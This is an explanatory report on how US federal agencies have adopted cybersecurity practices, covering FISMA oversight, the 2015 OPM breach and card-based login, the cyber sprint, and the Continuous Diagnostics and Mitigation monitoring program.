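# The record of US federal agencies in adopting modern cybersecurity practices

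## How federal security rules are made and how compliance is measured

US federal agencies hold tax returns, medical claims, personnel files and other data that foreign spies and criminals want. For more than twenty years, federal law has required agencies to protect the systems that store this data. Presidents, the White House budget office and a specialist cybersecurity agency have also ordered them to adopt particular protections. Agencies have complied unevenly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, has kept information security on its list of government-wide high-risk areas since 1997, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* overview. The record also bears on the newer question of how safe the most capable AI models would be if government, rather than a company, built and guarded them.

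### Who gives the orders

Federal security rules are based on FISMA, the information security law that Congress passed in 2002 and rewrote in 2014. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it, in proportion to the harm a breach would do. Each agency must write and carry out a security program. Each year its inspector general, who works inside the agency but investigates independently of its managers, must evaluate that program or have an outside auditor do it. CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024), a joint study by the inspectors general through their council, describes the main change of 2014, which was to assess whether an agency's security works in addition to whether the agency complies with the rules.

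FISMA leaves the specific requirements to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets security policy for civilian agencies. OMB issues them by memorandum. A typical memorandum, *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), ties the yearly measurement of agencies to federal standards and to each agency's progress on zero trust. Sometimes a president acts first, as President Biden did in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which started the government-wide push for zero trust.

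The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards that other agencies cite, but it does not enforce them. Its Cybersecurity Framework groups security work into functions such as identifying what an agency owns, protecting it, detecting intruders, responding, and recovering.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps defend civilian networks. It can issue binding operational directives, which usually set deadlines, and emergency directives when a threat is active. However, Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reported the DHS inspector general's conclusion that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time. CISA can set deadlines, publish guidance and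 follow up with agencies, but an agency head who misses a deadline answers to someone outside CISA.

For example, after the 2021 executive order, OMB told agencies to adopt endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual laptops and servers for signs of intrusion. CISA then used money from that year's pandemic relief act to start buying the software for 54 agencies, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* (2024).

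OMB's memoranda and CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems, which hold classified information or support military and intelligence work and follow separate rules. The Defense Department also reports its progress on a classified scorecard, so public figures for the "largest agencies" usually cover only 23 of the 24 agencies in the group, which is defined by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990.

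### Five practices and four dates

Five practices recur in these orders:

- Strong authentication asks for more than a password at login, so that an attacker who steals or guesses one still cannot get in.
- Device inventories and continuous monitoring deal with the forgotten server or unmanaged laptop where an intruder can settle without anyone noticing.
- Event logging keeps records of activity on systems. It stops nobody at the door, but without it defenders may never find an intruder who stays quiet for months, or learn what the intruder took.
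- Zero trust checks every request for access, wherever it comes from, to keep someone who has broken into one machine from wandering to the rest.
- Patching closes known software flaws before attackers use them.

Government adoption of any of these practices has at least four dates: when the practice became available, when someone with authority ordered it, when compliance was due, and when a measured share of agencies had it in place. The distinction matters for assigning blame, because a ten-year gap between availability and the order is a failure of the people who write the rules, while a ten-year delay after the due date is a failure of agencies or of whoever declined to fund them.

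Agencies have been slow to comply with CISA's rules for cloud software. After the SolarWinds compromise, CISA drew up secure settings for the cloud business applications that agencies use. In December 2024 it ordered agencies to adopt them by June 2025. Starks reported that the inspector general found 88 of 102 civilian agencies had not put all the mandatory settings in place. In February 2026, eight months after the deadline, 78 still had not.

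The test was strict, since an agency failed if it missed a single setting. But the settings agencies missed included important ones, such as enforcing multifactor authentication and blocking outdated login methods.

### What the evidence tests

Most of what the public knows about agencies' compliance comes from the agencies' own reports, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Their findings often seem to contradict one another, mainly because they test different things.

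Each agency's chief information officer reports to OMB on a list of metrics, such as the percentage of devices the agency scans within a given time. OMB converts the answers into points, with 100 for the best possible result on everything. This measures coverage, and mostly on the agency's word, though in fiscal year 2023 CISA's monitoring program began collecting some of the data automatically. (The federal fiscal year 2023 ran from October 2022 through September 2023.)

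Inspectors general look further in. They or their auditors test a representative subset of systems and rate the program on a five-level scale:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc |
| 2 | Defined |
| 3 | Consistently implemented |
| 4 | Managed and measurable |
| 5 | Optimized |

OMB treats level 4 as effective. An agency that has a policy and follows it everywhere, but does not measure the results well enough to manage by them, is at level 3 and is normally rated "not effective". That rating covers a wide range of agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general reported that the department received it for the sixth year in a row in fiscal 2025, with level 3 on the core metrics that auditors check every year and level 1 on the supplemental ones they check less often. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration's program fell below the baseline in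 nine of ten areas that year and reached the top level in the tenth, incident response. GAO recommended that OMB adopt a more precise scale than effective or not effective. OMB did not agree that the scale lacked precision, and GAO has kept the recommendation open.

An inspector general may also rate a program effective below level 4 with a written justification. CIGIE gives the example of a small agency with simple systems, for which a higher rating would cost more than it was worth. The number of metrics that inspectors general assess also changes, from 52 in 2020 to 57 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 40 in 2023, so small changes in ratings from one year to the next deserve little weight. OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) shows that OMB helps write the metrics used to assess its own policies.

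GAO usually checks one requirement across many agencies, which makes its audits the best source on particular practices. Its general FISMA figures are weaker evidence. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that 8 of 23 programs were effective in fiscal 2022, but it based that count on the inspectors general's ratings, so the figure does not independently confirm them.

Measuring compliance depends on watchdogs having access to the facts. Government Executive (2026) noted the mass firings of inspectors general in 2025. It also reported that the DHS inspector general, whose office produced the cloud findings above, told lawmakers in March 2026 that department officials had denied his office information in 11 cases.

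### A plan, a purchase and a working control

Much of the confusion about federal security comes from counting written policies or purchased tools instead of controls that work. Under NIST's definition, which CIGIE cites, a control is effective only if the agency has implemented it correctly, it operates as intended, and it produces the desired result.

The Chemical Safety Board, a small agency that investigates industrial accidents, had formal, documented policies but did not consistently carry them out, so its auditors rated it at level 2. EPA OIG (2026), a report by the inspector general's office that oversees the board, found that the board had no documented process for checking that its inventory was accurate, did not properly monitor who used its most powerful administrator accounts, and had not set how long to keep audit logs.

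By the end of fiscal 2023, OMB reported that every agency had selected an endpoint software product, but deployment lagged behind purchasing. CISA had bought 1.2 million licenses and deployed a little over 750,000 of them, completing deployment at 36 of its 54 agencies. Across government, 76 agencies had the software on at least 80 percent of their known devices. An agency with a poor inventory can score well on this measure because devices it doesn't know about aren't counted. These figures also don't measure whether anyone reads the software's alerts.

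Hands-on testing comes closest to showing whether agency systems are secure, but few results are public. In fiscal 2023, CISA assessed 37 of the government's most important systems and reported 349 findings, an average of more than nine per assessment. Poor patching ranked first, as it had every year since fiscal 2021, followed by unsupported software and then by weaknesses that let attackers get past the login, such as weak or reused passwords.

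### The latest figures

The most recent government-wide figures, for fiscal 2023, are now three years old. The 23 largest civilian agencies averaged 87 out of 100 on self-reported metrics. Twelve scored in the 90s, up from one the year before. OMB reported that inspectors general judged only eight of the largest agencies effective in fiscal 2023, up from five in fiscal 2019 but no more than in 2022.

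The self-reported score is decent evidence that agencies were rolling out security measures quickly after the 2021 order, but poor evidence that those measures worked. Findings from inspectors general and CISA's testers deserve more weight on whether an intruder would have got in.

The other common headline, that about 60 percent of all agencies have effective programs, is true but rather misleading. CIGIE found that the share stayed near that level from 2020 through 2023, but small agencies raise it. In 2023, 43 of roughly 60 small agencies had programs rated effective, compared with a third of the large ones, which hold most of the data that attackers want. Simpler systems explain part of the difference, and the latitude that inspectors general have with small agencies may explain some more.

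Agencies also reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal 2023, up 9.9 percent. A rise or fall in this count is a poor measure of security, because agencies credited much of the increase to better detection and about 99 percent of the incidents were minor or negligible. Only 11 met the threshold for a major incident. The largest category, at 38 percent, was staff breaking acceptable-use rules. OMB inferred from this that many agencies can detect violations but have no automatic way to prevent them.

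Reports on single agencies since then suggest no dramatic change. Bracken (2026), in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*, reported that the IRS program had improved in some areas but was still not effective. The Federal Reserve's program was also rated ineffective. Bracken (2026), in *Fed watchdog pushes central bank toward more streamlined IT operations*, reported that the Fed's inspector general attributed this partly to changes in the FISMA method, along with decentralized IT and old recommendations that had not been addressed. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, auditors made 19 recommendations, only two of them new. The department did not concur, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site.

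### GAO's two totals

GAO has published two counts of its cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 that appear to conflict. *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* (GAO, 2024) reports 1,610 recommendations, of which agencies had implemented 1,043 by May 2024, leaving 567 open. An April blog post (GAO, 2026) reports about 4,000, of which about 3,300 had been acted on, leaving roughly 700.

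The smaller count covers only public reports. It includes recommendations on national strategy, privacy, and the protection of power grids and other critical infrastructure, as well as on agencies' own networks. GAO had made 839 recommendations on securing federal systems and information, and 221 of them, or 26 percent, were still open.

GAO does not limit the larger count to public reports, and the post mentions a State Department review that alone produced hundreds of recommendations. Many of these are not public, presumably because a list of unfixed vulnerabilities would help attackers. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) counted 95 recommendations still open for State's chief information officer, some of them about IT purchasing rather than security, and classed 71 as sensitive. Such restricted work is the most likely reason for the gap. Two more years of auditing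 could hardly explain it, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies ‘Critical’ Measures to Protect National Cyber Systems* had already reported an earlier GAO tally of 3,000 recommendations made and 1,000 open.

It is hard to tell from either total whether agencies are unusually slow on security. ExecutiveGov reported in July 2026 that agencies had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier across all subjects. The 74 percent for federal systems includes recent recommendations that agencies have had little time to act on, so security looks fairly ordinary by comparison. The recommendations also vary widely in importance. GAO's *Information Security* page lists 40 open recommendations from a November 2026 audit of zero trust. In those for the Agriculture and Commerce departments, GAO calls on them to document their most important systems' progress toward zero trust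 and fill gaps in their plans, which either department could do without making any system harder to break into.

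## Strong authentication and the OPM breach

Federal agencies have been under orders to adopt strong authentication for longer than any of the other four practices. The president ordered it for federal computers in 2004, but ten years later most users at civilian agencies could still log in with a password alone. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, discovered that intruders had stolen the background investigation files of 21.5 million people. Within months, civilian agencies nearly doubled their use of strong authentication.

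### How a card login works

The federal form of strong authentication is the PIV card (for "personal identity verification"), a smart card that also serves as a badge and door key. Its chip holds a private key, a long secret number that never leaves the card, and a certificate vouching that the matching public key belongs to the cardholder. A login takes four steps:

1. The employee inserts the card and types a PIN, which unlocks the chip.
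2. The agency's server sends the card a random number that it has not used before.
3. The chip signs that number with the private key and returns the signature.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the certificate is still valid, and opens the session.

A user who logs in with a password sends the secret itself every time, so anyone who captures it with a fake website or keystroke-recording software can reuse it from anywhere. A smart card instead signs a number that the server will not accept again, so a recorded login can't be reused. The PIN is useless without the card. An intruder overseas who has only a stolen password therefore cannot log in to a system that requires the card.

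Intruders can get around the card. Malware on an employee's computer can work through a session the employee has already opened. A back door, a hidden entrance that an intruder installs after breaking in, skips the login entirely. The card also adds little if the system still accepts a password instead, as was usual in civilian agencies for a decade.

### Ten years of orders

President George W. Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12 (HSPD-12) in August 2004, committing the government to one secure form of identification that employees and contractors would use both to enter buildings and to log in to computers. NIST published the technical standard for the identification card the next year, and agencies began issuing them.

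Agencies got much further with issuing PIV cards than with using them. SecureIDNews' *Cyber sprint forces two-factor auth into fed government* put the share of agency staff with a card at more than 90 percent, when only 42 percent of civilian staff logged in with one. Biometric Update's *Federal agencies slow to adopt two factor authentication* said most agencies used the card to identify people and open doors, which disappointed Hildegard Ferraiolo, who led the PIV program at NIST.

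OMB tried again in February 2011 with memorandum M-11-11. According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014*, the memorandum required agencies to upgrade their existing systems to use PIV cards by the start of fiscal 2012, in October 2011. New systems had to use them before going live. Until an agency complied, it was not supposed to spend its technology refresh money on other things.

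That order was strict and tied to funding, yet the Office of Management and Budget's *Annual Report to Congress* (2015) shows that agencies had made little progress three years after the deadline. At the largest agencies, 72 percent of users had to log in with strong authentication, but the Defense Department, which had its own earlier smart card, raised that average. Without Defense, the figure was 41 percent, against a target of 75 percent. The departments of Labor, State, and Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Small Business Administration all reported zero, and OPM reported 1 percent.

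Administrators' accounts mattered most because whoever controls one can change systems and read other people's data. Eighteen of the largest agencies did not require the card for most of these accounts.

The technology was probably not the obstacle, since other agencies had managed to adopt strong authentication. The General Services Administration had reached 95 percent adoption. In a single year, adoption rose from 30 to 88 percent at the Commerce Department and from zero to 69 percent at the Environmental Protection Agency.

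### How the intruders got into OPM

OPM ran background investigations for most of the government, and its files recorded applicants' debts, drug use and mental health. The fullest public account of their theft is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff wrote after a year of investigation. Krebs on Security (2016) summarized the report's timeline.

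The first intruder gained access in July 2012 and installed malware called Hikit, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM found out on March 20, 2014, when US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, warned it that data was leaving its network. The two agencies decided to watch the intruder for a while to gather intelligence. Meanwhile, the intruder stole manuals that amounted to a map of OPM's systems and their key users.

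While OPM was monitoring one intruder in its network, it did not notice the arrival of a second. On May 7, 2014, someone posing as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations, logged in with the contractor's OPM credentials, installed malware and created a back door. Meanwhile, the first intruder was getting close to the background investigation files and had put keystroke recorders on the computers of several database administrators. On May 27 OPM removed the first intruder in an operation it called the "Big Bang" and believed its network was clean.

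The second intruder, who was still in OPM's systems, copied the background investigation files in July and August 2014. In December, the intruder copied 4.2 million personnel records, which OPM kept in a data center at the Interior Department. On March 26, 2015, the intruder began taking fingerprint data, eventually covering 5.6 million people. OPM found the first sign of the intrusion on April 15, 2015, more than eleven months after the KeyPoint login. A case study by ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, gives the same sequence of events.

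The majority staff thought a group called Axiom probably carried out the first breach and another called Deep Panda the second, Federal News Network reported. Security companies have tied both groups to China. OPM kept such poor logs that the country will never know for certain everything the attackers took, according to the majority's text, which Nextgov quoted in *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

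The breach also damaged American spying. The CIA did its own background checks, so a CIA officer posing as a diplomat would be missing from OPM's files. Anyone who held the files could look for such officers by comparing them with an embassy's staff list. Krebs on Security, citing the *Washington Post*, wrote that the CIA pulled a number of officers out of Beijing for this reason.

### The inspector general's warnings

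OPM's own auditors had complained for years that the agency did not require card logins. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2013* reported that no OPM system required a PIV card, contrary to the 2011 memorandum. The audit came out in November 2013, six months before the second intruder logged in.

The following year's audit made the same finding for all 47 of OPM's major applications. More seriously, it found that eleven of them were running without a valid authorization, the formal decision by which managers accept a system's risks after testing its security. Two of the eleven hosted more than 65 percent of the systems that OPM operated itself. Two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. OPM also had no accurate central list of its servers and databases.

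The auditors recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorized systems. OPM's information office replied that it would keep authorizations current and avoid interrupting the agency's mission. In testimony to Congress, Esser (2015), who ran audits for the inspector general, argued for administrative sanctions against those who ignored FISMA's requirements. He also acknowledged that his own office co-owned one of the unauthorized systems.

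The 2014 audit was published in November, after the background files had been stolen, but acting on the earlier audits could have prevented the theft. OPM had little to spend on cybersecurity, however. According to budget tables in the House majority's report, it spent about $7 million a year from fiscal 2013 to 2015, and in 2015 that was the smallest amount of any agency listed.

### Contractors, vendors and the Democrats' reply

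Private companies other than KeyPoint were also involved. Employees of SRA, a contractor, helped run OPM's daily security operations. After the first breach, OPM brought in another firm, Imperatis, to improve its infrastructure.

OPM's security director recommended tools from the security firm Cylance in March 2014, according to Route Fifty's *Lessons from the OPM breach* (2016). OPM did not use them until thirteen months later, after it had found the second intruder. Over the next six weeks, the tools repeatedly found malicious code.

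A company called CyTech demonstrated its product at OPM on April 21, 2015, and press reports credited it with discovering the breach. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016) rejected this, because OPM had found the malware five or six days before the demonstration. The Republican majority's date for the discovery, April 15, fits the Democrats' account. The Republicans complained instead that OPM had kept and used CyTech's software without paying for it, which they believed was illegal.

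Representative Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, released a rival staff memo on the same day as the majority's account. In *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), the House Oversight Committee Democrats objected that the Republicans had largely passed over contractors, although the attackers had also stolen data from private companies and federal contracts had inadequate security requirements. They said the Republicans had also ignored that OPM caught the intruders, whom nobody in the intelligence community had noticed, with tools deployed by its chief information officer, Donna Seymour. They also said the Republicans had treated Seymour unfairly, since the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, had demanded her resignation before the investigation began.

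The point about contractors is a good one, but it does not excuse OPM, which decided what contractors needed to log in. The point about detection is true but weaker than it sounds, because the second intruder had been inside for a long time and OPM had been slow to use Cylance's tools. The inspector general had been asking for card logins since 2012, so it is hard to blame Seymour, or any other single official, for the problem.

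### Would a card have stopped the theft?

The House Oversight Committee listed as its first key finding that the OPM breach was preventable. Its majority staff wrote that two-factor login for remote users, which by their account OPM adopted in early 2015, "would have precluded continued access by the intruder".

The claim is most convincing for May 7, 2014, when the second intruder got in with someone else's credentials. If OPM had required a card to log in that way, those credentials alone would not have worked, and the intruder would have needed another way in.

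The argument is much less convincing for any later date. The intruder soon had a back door, which does not depend on logging in. The majority's own timeline dates the start of the fingerprint theft to March 26, 2015, probably after OPM had adopted two-factor remote login. The committee could not establish exactly how the first intruder got in, so nobody can say whether requiring a card to log in would have kept that intruder out.

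The evidence on remote access also conflicts. The inspector general recorded in 2013 that OPM already enforced two-factor login for remote access, and in 2014 that the remote connection required a PIV card, or a token for devices such as iPads. If that was true of every user, KeyPoint's stolen credentials should not have been enough to log in remotely.

OPM's rule requiring PIV cards probably did not hold for every user. In a later audit quoted by FedScoop, the inspector general described a loophole that, until early fiscal 2016, let people using devices OPM had not issued reach its network without a PIV card. It is not known whether the second intruder used this loophole.

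The majority's more cautious claim, that basic controls and faster use of new tools could have delayed or limited the theft, seems right. Calling the theft "preventable" goes further than the evidence. Requiring card logins for individual applications might have helped as much as requiring them at the network's edge. The keystroke recorders on the administrators' computers suggest that the first intruder expected passwords to be useful, and they would have been, because none of OPM's major applications required a card.

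### The 2015 cyber sprint

In June 2015 the federal chief information officer, Tony Scott, launched a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint". According to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s *Annual Report to Congress* (2016), agencies had to look for signs of known attackers, patch critical flaws, cut back administrators' privileges and speed up strong authentication. OMB raised the target for administrators' use of strong authentication to 100 percent.

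The White House then published every agency's score. Scott announced in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century* that civilian agencies' use of strong authentication had risen from 42 to 72 percent for all users, and from 33 to nearly 75 percent for administrators. The figure for all users had reached 81 percent by November 16.

The table compares the pace before, during and after the sprint. The first two rows assume that nobody used a card at the start, which overstates the agencies' pace in the second row.

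| Period | Share of civilian users | Points gained | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSPD-12 to April 2015 (10 years 8 months) | 0 to 42% | 42 | About 4 a year |
| OMB's 2011 memorandum to April 2015 (4 years 2 months) | 0 to 42% at best | 42 at most | At most 10 a year |
| April to July 2015 | 42 to 72% | 30 | 10 a month |
| End of July to mid-November 2015 | 72 to 81% | 9 | About 2.6 a month |

Agencies gained at least as much in an average month around the sprint as they had in a year under the 2011 memorandum. If most of the gain came during the 30-day sprint itself, rather than evenly over the roughly three months between measurements, the pace was closer to 30 points a month. Progress had almost stopped just before the sprint, with the civilian figure rising only from 41 percent in September 2014 to 42 percent the following April.

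The gains were uneven. FCW's *After the cyber sprint* reported that Veterans Affairs rose from 10 to 81 percent and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from zero to 78, while the Education and Energy departments declined. Some of the decline may be because OMB tightened the definition of strong authentication during the sprint so that generally only the PIV card counted. By November, nine agencies required the card for at least 95 percent of their administrators, up from none a year earlier, while the Energy Department required it for 7 percent.

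OPM reported requiring strong authentication for 1 percent of its users in fiscal 2014 and 97 percent in July 2015. According to FCW, the figure had already reached 42 percent by April, before the sprint and at about the time OPM found the second intruder. The 1 percent were administrators, all of whom used the card, while no ordinary user had to. Yet the inspector general reported that more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required a card in fiscal 2014. The 1 percent and 95 percent figures can both be correct if OMB counted people who could not log in without a card and the inspector general counted machines. An employee whose office computer required a card might still have been able to log in with a password from another device.

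OMB also tried to show that the cards reduced security incidents, but its evidence is poor. It estimated that PIV cards could have prevented 44 percent of civilian cybersecurity incidents in fiscal 2015. It counted whole categories of incidents, including malicious software, policy violations and suspicious network activity, reasoning that people behave better when they are not anonymous and that the cards can also sign emails. If an employee emailed personal data without encrypting it, OMB would count that as an incident a card might have prevented.

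These incidents fell by about 1 percent over that year, from 6,390 in the first quarter to 6,314 in the fourth. OMB noted a drop of about 16 percent between the second and fourth quarters as card use rose, but the second quarter was the year's peak. The better argument for the card is that it stops a particular and common kind of attack.

### What the sprint did not count

The sprint's figures covered only login to an agency's network. Many of the applications that held data, such as payroll or case files, had their own usernames and passwords. An agency could score 97 percent even if an intruder who got into the network another way needed only a password to open each of these applications.

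In June 2016, OPM told the House committee that it had finished deploying strong authentication for all users. That year's audit, which FedScoop reported on, found that only 2 of OPM's 46 major applications enforced PIV login. OPM had secured network login within months of the breach, but almost all of the application upgrades that OMB had wanted by October 2011 had still not been made five years later.

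### Phishing-resistant login

Many organizations adopted a cheaper second factor, a short code that the user reads from a phone and types in. The code stops someone who has only an old stolen password, but a fake login page can ask for it too and pass it to the real site within seconds. PIV cards and security keys, the small devices that some technology companies gave their staff, resist this attack because they answer a challenge that a fake site cannot usefully pass on. In January 2022 OMB changed the federal standard, telling agencies to use phishing-resistant methods for their staff and to offer one to members of the public who log in to federal websites.

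OPM now does fairly well on strong authentication. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) reported that the agency had implemented multifactor login for ordinary users and that its public-facing systems consistently supported phishing-resistant login. Members of the public may still be able to choose a weaker method, since supporting phishing-resistant login does not mean requiring it. The auditors rated OPM's identity and access management at level 3.

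OPM's auditors rated its overall security program at level 2, with an average score of 2.49 out of 5. They also found 35 systems with more than 740 security controls that OPM had met only partly or not at all, but only 208 open plans for tracking the risks. Ten years after the breach, OPM had largely fixed the weakness it was notorious for, but the auditors still found policies that it did not consistently carry out.

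For the rest of government, the best recent evidence is the audit of CISA's cloud security orders that Starks described, which found gaps in multifactor login and in the blocking of outdated login methods. Some older email connections don't support a second factor, so if an agency leaves them on, anyone with an employee's password may be able to read that employee's mail, even if the agency requires a card or key elsewhere.

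## Device inventories, continuous monitoring and patching

In 2014 the Office of Personnel Management had no accurate central list of its servers and databases. An agency cannot protect a server it has forgotten about, so an inventory is the first of four steps that agencies should repeat continuously: find every device, check it for flaws, report the results, and fix the flaws. Since 2012 the government's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program has supplied tools for the first three steps. The government has set deadlines for the fourth in a series of binding operational directives. The newest directive's deadlines take effect on December 7, 2026.

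### How CDM works

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started CDM, and CISA now runs it. In 2020 DHS expected the program to cost $10.9 billion through 2031, according to GAO. That total includes what agencies spend to run the tools, because DHS covers only the initial cost. Private contractors known as integrators install and configure the tools. Agencies may also use tools they bought elsewhere if the tools meet the program's requirements.

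Take a web server that someone set up for a short project and left running. CDM should deal with it in four stages:

1. A scanning tool detects the server on the agency's network and gives it an identifier. Other tools list its software, its settings and any known flaws.
2. A collection point compares this information with what the agency expects. It checks, for instance, whether the settings match a federal benchmark, which is a standard set of secure settings.
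3. The agency's dashboard displays any mismatch and alerts staff to the most urgent problems.
4. CISA's federal dashboard draws on every agency's dashboard, so CISA and OMB can see how many agencies have the same problem.

Each agency also gets a risk score, which DHS uses to compare agencies. The score depends on things like the type of each flaw, how long it has been there and how important the affected system is.

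All of this belongs to asset management, one of CDM's four capability areas. The others are network security management, data protection management, and identity and access management, which covers the people who use the network. DHS planned to begin with asset management, but in 2018 it decided that agencies could work on all four at once.

### Three agencies in 2020

GAO's 2020 audit examined asset management at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. GAO sorted agencies into three groups by size and picked the department in each group that was furthest along in buying CDM tools. It then picked one agency within each of the two larger departments. GAO acknowledged that three agencies cannot represent the whole government, but these three should have been ahead of most.

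All three had installed tools and a dashboard, and they reported finding hardware they had not known was on their networks. But none had an accurate count of its devices.

The main problem was duplicate entries. In one part of one agency's network, the tools gave about 40 percent of devices at least two identifiers each, a rate that would turn 1,000 real devices into at least 1,400 inventory entries. Such errors affect every figure based on the count, including the risk score and the percentages that agencies report under FISMA.

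The agencies also had to record which system each device supported, because CDM treats a device as authorized only if it belongs to a known system. The FAA had linked hardware to six of its roughly 200 systems. It planned to add about six more, and its staff said these twelve systems supported all the others. The Indian Health Service had not linked any hardware to its systems in the CDM tools. It had the information in its own documents, but in a format the tools could not read, and it lacked the staff to retype it.

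The later steps had their own problems:

- **Software:** The tool that the Small Business Administration's integrator supplied made the agency's devices crash, so the agency did not use it.
- **Settings:** The FAA ran 19 operating systems and compared 14 of them with federal benchmarks. It had defined its own approved variations for only three. Its staff called that work a low priority because DHS ignored the variations when it calculated the federal risk score.
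- **Flaws:** All three agencies scanned for flaws on a schedule and recorded when they first found one. None recorded when they fixed it.
- **Licenses:** The Indian Health Service let the license for its scanner expire in mid-2019 and did not get a new one until October. In the meantime it could not update the scanner to look for newly discovered flaws.

The missing repair dates seem especially serious because the patching directives regulate how long an agency takes to fix a flaw, and without those dates an agency can't use CDM to work that out.

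Unsurprisingly, none of the three agencies used its dashboard to make security decisions, relying on other tools instead. DHS had by then hired a contractor to build completely new dashboards, because agencies across the government were having trouble with the old ones. The program's own performance figures were more favorable. DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2020) counted 52 agencies, 18 of them large, that were sending risk scores to the federal dashboard, but GAO had concluded that the scores of the three agencies it examined did not accurately reflect their security.

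The way DHS set up the program is partly to blame. Officials at five of the eight agencies GAO interviewed could not directly supervise the integrators working on their networks and had to send complaints to the contractor through DHS. Officials at five agencies also complained that the integrators' first teams were competent but their replacements often were not.

GAO made 15 recommendations, and the agencies agreed to all of them. By May 2025, nearly five years later, DHS, the FAA and the Small Business Administration had carried out all of theirs. The Indian Health Service had not finished two of its three, which were to document its hardware inventory and to compare its settings with federal benchmarks.

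### The 2025 survey

GAO returned to CDM in June 2025 with a survey of the 23 largest civilian agencies. It judged the program against CISA's four goals:

| Goal | GAO's verdict | What agencies told GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce exposure to known flaws and insecure settings | Met | 22 of 23 found CDM helpful |
| Improve response to incidents | Met | 14 of 23 saw at least some improvement |
| Let agencies and CISA see the state of federal security | Partly met | 21 of 23 had not fully implemented network security and data protection |
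| Streamline FISMA reporting | Partly met | 4 had automated some of it; 7 had to correct the data by hand |

The two "met" verdicts are rather generous. GAO based them on CDM's design and officials' opinions of it, and did not measure whether agencies had fewer flaws than before. The second verdict is especially weak because nine agencies did not report an improvement. Four of the nine used their own incident response tools, as the program allows, so the lack of a reported improvement at those four is poor evidence against CDM, though it doesn't support CDM either.

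Still, 22 of 23 is a strong endorsement from people who have to use the program. Of the 21 agencies that gave an opinion on the CDM office at CISA, 19 were satisfied with how it received their concerns and 17 with how it resolved them.

Data quality had not improved enough since 2020. Sixteen of the 23 agencies reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices. Seven agencies had to correct FISMA data by hand, three of them every time and the other four between 20 and 50 percent of the time. OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 percent of government-furnished equipment through CDM, but duplicate records make it hard for an agency to know whether it has met that requirement.

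GAO recommended that CISA set milestones for cleaning up the data. DHS agreed, but replied that data quality is a daily responsibility and doesn't suit milestones. DHS has a point, because an inventory goes out of date whenever someone connects a new device. But CISA's plan already had thresholds for acceptable quality, and CISA could have set a date for each agency to reach them.

Network security and data protection, two of the program's four capability areas, were further behind. Several agencies said they were waiting for guidance from CISA, which intended to rework both areas. DHS told GAO that CISA would give agencies strategies by June 2026 and a roadmap by the end of 2026, about fourteen years after the program began.

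Fifteen agencies had difficulty with the cost of running the tools, and some found that license renewals did not line up with the government's budget year. Twelve cited staff turnover at CISA, an integrator or another outside party.

CISA also wanted direct access to agencies' endpoint detection software so that its analysts could hunt for the same attacker across many agencies at once. By March 2025 it had full access at five large agencies and partial access at another five. DHS pointed out that CISA has no authority to make an agency take part.

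### Devices that the scanners miss

CDM was developed around computers on an agency's own network, but agencies now keep much of their data in the cloud, on machines owned by outside companies. They also have a growing number of networked devices that aren't conventional computers, such as building controls, sensors and hospital equipment.

The cloud company and the agency share the work of monitoring a cloud system. The company scans for flaws and sends the agency regular security reports. The agency must read them, monitor the parts it controls, and collect and review the activity logs. CDM has not helped much with this. Five of the 23 agencies in the 2025 survey told GAO that CDM did not help at all with managing cloud assets. CISA had a cloud strategy by then but had not worked out what resources it would need.

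In June 2026 GAO reported on two cloud systems at each of four agencies. Only three of the eight systems had full continuous monitoring, two at the Transportation Department and one at the State Department. State could not show that it had reviewed the provider's reports for its other system, and said a reorganization had moved the teams responsible.

The Department of Veterans Affairs requires its staff to collect logs from all cloud systems, but it gave GAO no evidence that anyone had collected or reviewed them for either system GAO examined. The Small Business Administration had written plans for managing vulnerabilities in both of its systems but could not produce a scan report for either. It also gave GAO an unsigned security plan for one system and promised a signed copy, but never sent it.

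GAO graded the agencies on the evidence they supplied, so some may have been doing more than they could prove, although a team that scans a system every month should be able to produce at least one report. An earlier audit, in 2023, had a similar result at four other agencies, including DHS, the department responsible for CDM. None of the four had fully adopted all the cloud practices that GAO checked.

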